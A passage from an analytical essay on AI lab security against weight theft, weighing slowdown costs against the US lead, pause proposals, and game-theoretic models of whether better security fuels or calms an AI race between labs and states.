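| The same, with a larger slowdown | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.63 | 0.70 | No |
| Security that stops few thieves | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.68 | 0.70 | No |
| Theft of a model that soon goes out of date | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.86 | 0.88 | No |
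| Theft of an automated AI researcher | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.57 | 0.46 | Yes |

In the second case, security helps the leader overall as long as the leader keeps more than about 78% of its speed. The fourth case shows that weak security can be worse than none, because the leader slows down and the thief often succeeds anyway. The last two cases suggest a compromise between the two sides. A lab might reasonably put speed first while a theft would do it little harm, and accept a 30% slowdown once it has a model that can do most of its research.

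The assumption that the edge shrinks in proportion to speed favors security too much when the lead is short. Chinese models were recently about 5 points behind on the Epoch Capabilities Index, where the frontier has been rising by 14 points a year. Suppose China gains the same 14 points a year through its own work, and American labs slow to 90% of their pace, or 12.6 points. After one year, the gap falls from 5 points to 3.6, so the leader keeps 72% of its edge. With the chances of theft from the second case, the edge is worth about 0.65 with security and 0.70 without, so the leader is better off without security. If the lead had been a full year, or 14 points, the leader would have kept the 90% that Aschenbrenner's comparison assumes.

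This calculation assumes that China's pace doesn't depend on leaks. If stolen methods accounted for a tenth of that pace, stopping the leaks would slow both sides equally and the gap would stay at 5 points.

If only one American lab accepts a 10% slowdown to improve security, its American competitors gain on it. Aschenbrenner calls this a tragedy of the commons, in which each lab avoids a slowdown that all of them should accept in the national interest. A rule that applied to every lab would remove much of the problem.

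The test measures only the effect on the lead, but security has other benefits, such as helping to protect a lab against sabotage. Thiergart warns that if a rival sabotaged a lab just as AI began to speed up its own development, the lab might never catch up. Even a lab without a lead would have reason to guard against that.

### Securing early, late or at the threshold

A lab can build up its security gradually, add it quickly near the end, or stop when it reaches a dangerous capability and wait until its defences are ready. In an invented example, that capability is three years away at full speed. If gradual security work slows the lab by 10% throughout, it loses 3.6 months of progress. If the lab works at full speed for two years and then at 60% while it rushes to add security in the third, it loses 4.8 months. If it does nothing until it reaches the capability and then has to stop for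 18 months, it loses those 18 months. A stop that long would erase a lead of 4 to 8 months, since it is more than twice as long.

Aschenbrenner wants labs to start tightening security early. He expects the US government to demand a crackdown eventually, and thinks sudden, extreme measures would slow research much more than gradual ones. He would begin with protections that private firms can manage, then add stricter ones with government help as China's spying intensifies.

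Starting early also has disadvantages. The lab takes on the burden of security even if dangerous models arrive much later than expected, and AI may later make some security work cheaper by finding software flaws faster. But AI can do less to shorten the time needed to build secure facilities and vet staff, so a lab that delays all its security work may still face a long wait for both.

Labs may do better to start by protecting the weights of unreleased models and the few breakthroughs that rivals are unlikely to find for themselves. Aschenbrenner would protect algorithmic secrets first, but protecting them interferes most with research, and today's secrets are probably worth much less to a rival than he expected.

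Dario Amodei has proposed a limited version of stopping to wait. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) argues that an extra year or two before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the danger, if labs used the time for safety research. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) rejects a general pause but calls for a speed limit on AI that improves AI. After training a much more capable model, a lab would wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help build future models. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic will start with only 14 days, which it may increase.

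The leader would lose part of its lead during the wait unless its rivals waited too. Lifland estimates that a 60 to 90 day rule would delay the full automation of AI research by about 2 months, and the automation of nearly all office work by 3.5 to 5 months. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model and estimates that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. These delays are longer than a single wait because the rule applies to each new model. Research continues during each wait because the lab can still use its previous model. Both estimates depend on the same model of AI progress, so their agreement is weak confirmation.

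The American lead has been measured at 4 to 8 months, so a four-month delay would use up between half and all of it. The delay would also give much less time than the year or two that Amodei wants. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) accepts Amodei's answer to worries about China, that the United States has other ways to slow China down and is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. This answer is easier to accept if the lead is 8 months than if it is 4. Lifland thinks safety will take many years of slower development, far longer than the lead, so he wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate a slowdown with China.

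A waiting period also needs good security. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a rule that, for a fixed period, would block every internal use of a new model except safety testing. The period would start at 10 days and might rise to 90, because more capable models can have problems that take longer to find. If a thief took the model on the day its training ended and had it running within a month, the thief could use it for AI research a month before an American lab that waited 60 days.

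Competition between American labs is another obstacle. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that there was "zero chance" of a slowdown, even leaving China aside, because Elon Musk would never agree to one. Anthropic's postponed training run shows that a lab will sometimes delay on its own, but a few weeks is much less time than reaching SL5 would take.

In 2026, RAND proposed a "Freedom of Action" strategy to keep the United States' options open (summarised in Clark, 2026, *Import AI 473*). It considers seven possible courses for the country, from dominance to a worldwide halt. The right one depends on how close the danger is, whether any country can gain a decisive advantage, and whether rivals can agree to restraint or be forced to accept it. Because nobody knows these things yet, RAND recommends spending money now on ways to monitor advanced AI, verify agreements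 and respond to a crisis. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), another RAND paper, similarly puts avoiding disaster ahead of either winning the race or slowing it.

Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks the United States is mostly just accelerating, without investing in the ability to slow down. Keeping options open also costs money, and some of that spending will turn out to have been unnecessary. The SL5 Task Force still takes this approach, because it wants labs to be able to adopt SL5 without committing them to do so. A lab can fairly quickly restrict who hears about a new discovery, so it can wait until a discovery justifies the lost productivity. But a secure data centre takes years to build, so the lab has to start before it knows whether it will need one.

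## Whether better protection makes racing more or less likely

Better security could give countries more reason to race. A short post on the Effective Altruism Forum argues that theft makes winning a race to AGI less valuable, but also makes losing less bad, because the loser soon has a copy. Preventing theft makes winning more valuable and losing worse, and both changes strengthen the incentive to get there first. The post presents this effect only as plausible and does not claim that security does more harm than good.

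Some invented numbers show how it could work. Suppose that being the only country with AGI is worth 10, being without it is worth 0, and sharing it is worth 5 to each side. If the loser steals the model with probability q, winning is worth 10 − 5q on average and losing is worth 5q. A country races for the difference between the two:

10 × (1 − q)

When q is 0.6, the difference is 4. If better security cuts q to 0.2, the difference doubles to 8. Suppose racing raises a country's chance of winning by 20 percentage points, but the added danger does it 1 unit of harm. With weak security, the country gains 0.8 from racing, which is less than the harm, so it holds back. With strong security it gains 1.6, so it races. If the harm were 0.5, the country would race in both cases, and if it were 2, it would hold back in both, so security changes the decision only for a country that was already close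 to undecided.

The calculation also assumes that both countries improve their security together. But several leading Chinese labs publish their weights, so better American security would mainly affect China, which would have less to gain from holding back and stealing American models.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) divides the incentive to race into impatience for the benefits, each lab's disregard for the risk it imposes on others, and the contest to be first. Theft weakens only the last of these. A lab that is impatient or careless about the risk to others would still hurry if theft were impossible.

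### Why investors pay for models that states could steal

In *Hot Take*, Peter Jordan argues that if states can steal the big labs' models, nobody should be willing to spend much on building AGI. Yet OpenAI had just raised $40 billion explicitly to build it. Jordan finds this confusing and asks for an explanation.

One answer is that AI companies earn their returns early. Anthropic sold Claude Opus 4.5 for five months before a DeepSeek model matched it at hacking, and by then Anthropic was already working on its next model. If a model costs $500 million to train and brings in $200 million a month after running costs, it pays for itself in two and a half months. Investors can profit from a series of such models even if competitors soon match each one.

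A developer can also keep selling its model after a state steals it, because an intelligence agency that keeps its copy secret takes none of the developer's customers.

Investors may also be ignoring the risk. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) describes role-playing exercises in which people acted as governments and labs. Theft of weights or algorithmic secrets was among the most common events in all the games. It often surprised players late in the game, when they had neglected security and could no longer recover. These were only games, but real companies also change their behaviour surprisingly little after losing secrets to spies.

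Even investors who understand the risk may spend too much. *The AI investment race* (2026), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, models AI as a contest in which the winner takes most of the revenue. Each firm gains partly at its competitors' expense, so together the firms invest more than the technology's benefits to society justify. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn find that in a large enough market, firms race even when achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explained to the Harris School of Public Policy that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it raced, so it may as well try to win.

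Jordan suspects that the answer may be the same as for open models, whose developers find funding even though they give the weights away. Their funding fits the first two explanations best, because it shows that a company can attract money without exclusive control of its weights. If so, better security would add little to the already strong commercial incentive to build AI. It could matter more to a government seeking military superiority, since theft would eliminate that advantage.

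Jordan's argument leaves out misuse, and he says the case for security is much stronger for anyone who mainly worries about misuse. He adds, though, that labs might be more reluctant to create dangerous capabilities if they were obviously insecure.

### Whether rivals who can see each other's models race less

In an online debate among people who work on AI risk, Trevor Levin argued that a model able to start a dash towards superhuman AI must not be stolen, because theft would put several countries or companies under enormous pressure to rush. Oliver Habryka, who helps run the forum LessWrong, doubted this. He thought a race would be worse if neither side could check its fear that the other had a decisive model, and he guessed that the best outcome would be for the major powers to have access to each other's models.

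Habryka gave two reasons. The first is that a country is less tempted to sprint if its rivals can catch up almost immediately, which is the Effective Altruism Forum's argument. He put more weight on the second, that access lets each side verify what the other has, and compared this to counting nuclear weapons. Suppose two countries are equally matched, but each sees a 30% chance that the other is well ahead. If being behind would be terrible, both will invest more to be safe. Each then sees the other investing more and increases its own investment again, though neither would have started if both had known they were equally matched.

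The nuclear analogy has weaknesses. A country that steals a rival's weights has the model, whereas counting a rival's bombs doesn't give it any bombs. A model may also help build a better one, while bombs do little to help build more bombs. And once a country has several thousand warheads, a few more hardly matter, but a country that obtains a powerful model and then stops improving it might soon be far behind.

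Countries could perhaps get the same reassurance without theft if they let each other use their models through an API. Habryka replied that a country could not be sure it was using its rival's strongest model, or that the rival had not deliberately weakened it. A stolen copy of the model is more convincing evidence, but only of what the rival had on the day of the theft.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, thought the main question was when labs would get extreme security, not whether they would. In his scenario, a lab builds a model that makes AI research ten times as fast. It does so for commercial reasons, despite the risk of theft. China steals the model at once, and the US government secures the lab only afterwards. China's research now gets the same boost, so the United States races towards much more capable AI to stay ahead. If the lab had been secured earlier, the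 United States would have had a larger lead and a stronger position in negotiations.

This largely answers the incentive objection if strong security is coming anyway. Delaying security does not prevent the race it might encourage, and gives the rival a powerful model before that race begins. A possible reply is that labs would have to pause to install the new defences. Greenblatt doubts that they would, and would rather save a pause for after they have very powerful AI, when the time would be more useful.

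Habryka disputes the assumption. He expects labs to remain vulnerable to state hackers unless someone makes a heroic effort, because hardly any modern computer system can keep them out. The recent reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic support his view of the labs' current security, but they provide less evidence about what the US government would do after it discovered that China had stolen an automated researcher.

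### Levin's example of a lost margin

Levin gave a numerical example of how a theft could remove the time for caution. Country X has a model that can do most AI research and needs two more steps to reach superintelligence. At full speed, each step takes X 4 months. Country Y obtains the same model but has only a fifth of the computing power, so each step takes it 20 months.

Neither side knows these numbers exactly. X is 80% confident that each of its own steps will take 2 to 8 months. It is less sure about Y and estimates 5 to 80 months for each of Y's steps. Levin concludes that X can count on only 5 months before Y reaches superintelligence. Without the weights, Y would have needed about 18 months to build a similar model, or 12 at the low end of the estimate. X could then have counted on 17 months (12 + 5).

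But the range of 5 to 80 months is for one step, and Y has to take two. If both go as quickly as X fears, Y needs 10 months.

| Time before Y reaches superintelligence | Y has the stolen model | Y builds its own first |
|---|---|---|
| Levin's cautious figure | 5 months | 17 months |
| Cautious figure with both steps counted | 10 months | 22 months |
| Central estimate | 40 months | 58 months |

On the cautious figures, X still loses 12 months to the theft, so Levin's main point holds after the correction. X needs 8 months at full speed and has 10, which leaves only 2 months for safety work and negotiation, compared with 14 if Y has to build the model itself.

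The example may still overstate the danger from Y. If the steps are easy for Y, they should be easy for X too. When both countries use the same model and methods, and speed depends only on computing power, Y always takes five times as long as X would using all its computing power. X could give half its computing power to safety and finish in 16 months, while Y would need 40. Y would win only if X put less than a fifth of its computing power into the race.

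X's fear therefore depends on what it doesn't know about Y, such as whether Y has hidden chips or a better method. Habryka's argument about verification is strongest here. But X learns nothing about Y when Y steals its model. Both sides would need access to each other's work to be calmed, and X may not have similar access to Y's.

### What formal models of a race assume

Economists and political scientists have built mathematical models of how rivals act when they can or cannot see each other's progress. None of the models described here includes the theft of a working AI model, but two of their findings are relevant to it. One is about how danger changes when rivals are close, and the other is about how slow detection undermines restraint.

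*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models two states developing a dangerous technology. Each state starts with some research capability, x, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows development, so a state's performance in the race is x − s. The state that performs better is more likely to win. The winner then uses the technology, which works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for both states. Winning safely is worth 1, a disaster is worth 0, and losing to a rival that uses the technology safely is worth 1 − η, where η, called enmity, measures how much a state dislikes losing.

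The result is simplest when the better performer always wins and both states know each other's capability. If the leader is ahead by Δ, its safety level is:

s = Δ/η, up to a maximum of 1

With η at 0.9, a leader ahead by 0.9 can be completely safe. If its lead is 0.45, its safety falls to 0.5. If a theft cut its lead from 0.9 to 0.09, its safety would fall to 0.1, which means a 90% chance of disaster if it wins. This supports Levin's view that stolen weights make a race more dangerous.

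When states learn a rival's capability, they compete less if they are far apart but cut safety to win if they are close. Which effect is larger depends on how decisive a small lead is. In one example from Emery-Xu and colleagues, openness is safer than secrecy until a performance advantage of 0.1 gives about a 65% chance of winning, and riskier beyond that point. AI could be past that point if an intelligence explosion makes a lead of a few months decisive.

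History offers examples of both effects. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviets were far ahead. The United States hurried to build missiles, and by 1961 it had 40 while the Soviet Union had 4. Better information would probably have calmed that race. Information had the opposite effect when the launch of Sputnik, also in 1957, publicly proved what the Soviets could do. The United States, which was close behind, sped up its own programme and launched a satellite within four months. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate the model, so they are weak evidence that it is right.

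Theft also puts the dangerous technology in two places. An extension of the model covers races in which the loser's carelessness can also cause a disaster. Each state then benefits less from its own caution, because the other might cause a disaster anyway. Each cuts its safety effort by up to 45% when the loser's safety matters as much as the winner's, η is 0.9, and neither state knows its own capability.

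*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives some support to the idea that a close competitor makes people careless. Volunteers playing a simplified race were much more likely to choose unsafe development just after their opponent had done so, even though they had far less to lose than governments do.

#### When a firm would stop

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, come closest to putting the Effective Altruism Forum's argument into mathematics. Two firms keep improving their technology until they choose to stop, and the risk of a disaster that ruins both rises as the more advanced firm goes on. If they can see each other stop, the furthest that either will go in one version of the model is:

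ln((β + γ/2)/λ₀) / κ

Here β is the rate at which a firm's prize grows with its own technology, λ₀ is the risk at the start, κ is how fast the risk grows, and γ is how strongly a firm's share of the prize depends on being ahead. With β at 0.3, λ₀ at 0.2 and κ at 0.4, the furthest point is about 1.0 when γ is 0 and the firms share the prize equally whatever they do, and about 3.5 when γ is 1.

If each firm could quickly steal whatever the other built, being ahead would matter less and γ would be lower. Better security would raise γ, and in this example the race could go more than three times as far before anyone stopped. However, the model assumes that the firms care about the disaster. It also assumes that a second firm with equally advanced technology adds no risk, which leaves out one of the main reasons to prevent theft.

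Each firm also needs to find out quickly when the other has stopped. If detection is too slow, both may race forever, because a firm that stopped would fall behind long before its rival noticed and stopped too. Faster detection usually helps, but when the firms only partly trust each other, a modest improvement can make each prefer to wait for proof that the other has stopped, so neither stops first. Detection then has to become faster still before stopping is safe again.

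#### When a firm would break an agreement

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, let firms slow down and speed up again. Safety research advances at a constant speed g, below the firms' top speed of 1, and there is no danger as long as neither firm's technology gets ahead of it. The firms can therefore agree to advance at speed g. But each sees the other's new models only after a delay of L, when they are released. A firm that secretly goes at full speed builds up a hidden lead of:

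L × (1 − g)

If safety research moves at half of full speed, a firm that cheats gains a lead equal to 3 months of full-speed work when its rival can respond only after 6 months, and 1 month when the delay is 2 months. The firms will not keep such an agreement at any delay if the risk of disaster is low, and they can keep it at any delay if the risk is high enough. At risks in between, they can keep it only if the delay is short enough.

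Spying could shorten the delay by revealing an unreleased model. Theft could also take away the cheat's hidden lead, which would make cheating less attractive. Both points support Habryka's argument. But Fudenberg and Koh suggest shortening the delay another way, by letting outside evaluators such as METR work inside the labs and report on their progress. This would warn rivals without giving them the model.

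### Keeping methods secret while revealing capabilities

A lab can keep its methods and weights secret while letting others know what its models can do. The Soviet Union did something similar with Sputnik, which demonstrated a capability without revealing how to build the rocket. The Manhattan Project, by contrast, hid both its techniques and its existence. Habryka's argument is mostly about secrecy over capabilities, and Levin's is mostly about theft of the model itself, so a country could act on both.

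A leader needs this openness as much as its rivals do. A country that is ahead but can't tell may assume that the other side is at least as far along, and so leave no extra time for safety. Its lead then does little good even if nobody steals anything. Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the American bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

But honest disclosure is hard to arrange. A government might hide its best model and show inspectors an older one, or exaggerate its progress, as Khrushchev did with Soviet missiles. Evaluators inside the labs could catch some of this deception among American companies. China and the United States seem unlikely to let each other's inspectors into their most secret laboratories, though either might accept a neutral body or checks on how data centres use their chips.

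News of a capability can also spur a rival that has no access to the methods. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) notes that OpenAI reported starting a concentrated effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in mathematics, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. In its warning about Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic told software companies to prepare, but it also let competitors know that such a model was possible. There is no public evidence that this warning changed a rival's plans.

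Ding models a lab that can warn defenders about a dangerous capability. In a numerical example, a rival responds to about 61% of public warnings by speeding up its own research. That share falls to about 8% when the lab can also warn some defenders confidentially, because a lab with a valuable lead can avoid revealing it publicly. The inputs are invented, but the example shows that it matters who learns of a capability, as well as whether anyone does.

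It may therefore be best to give the most detailed information to the defenders who need it and the governments whose fears drive the race, and less to other labs. Whether this calms a rival government depends on how far apart the two countries' models are. If American models are a year or more ahead of Chinese ones, good evidence of that could persuade China that sprinting was hopeless, or frighten it into sprinting if it thought losing would be disastrous. If they are only 4 months ahead, the evidence might encourage China to sprint.

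### Spying as a deterrent

Some strategists want rivals to be able to stop each other from seizing dominance. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, outlines how the threat of sabotaging or destroying a rival's data centres might sustain cooperation between the United States and China. The threat works only if each country can tell when the other is bidding for dominance, and spying is one way to tell. On this view, a lab that shut out every spy would weaken the deterrent that restrains both governments.

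*Against racing to AGI* likewise argues that attacks, or the threat of them, could stop a leader from rushing ahead. To use this strategy, a country would only need to know roughly how capable its rival's newest model is and whether a large training run or a burst of automated research has begun. It could learn this without stealing the weights, perhaps from a well-placed employee or a data centre's power use.

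Security designed to protect weights would still make such spying harder. Vetting and strict limits on who knows what would leave fewer people who could reveal a lab's progress, and isolated networks would make sabotage by hackers more difficult. A rival that could no longer monitor the lab or covertly sabotage it might resort to missiles, or attack because of a mistaken suspicion.

Deterrence by spying is fragile in other ways. The information arrives late and may be wrong, and each side has to guess what level of progress would provoke an attack. A spy who can report on a model may also be able to steal it. Discovering a spy in an especially sensitive post could make two governments more hostile, and in the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues, greater hostility leads both to take less care. Agreed inspections would give both sides better information with less risk of theft, but they require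 the two sides to cooperate.
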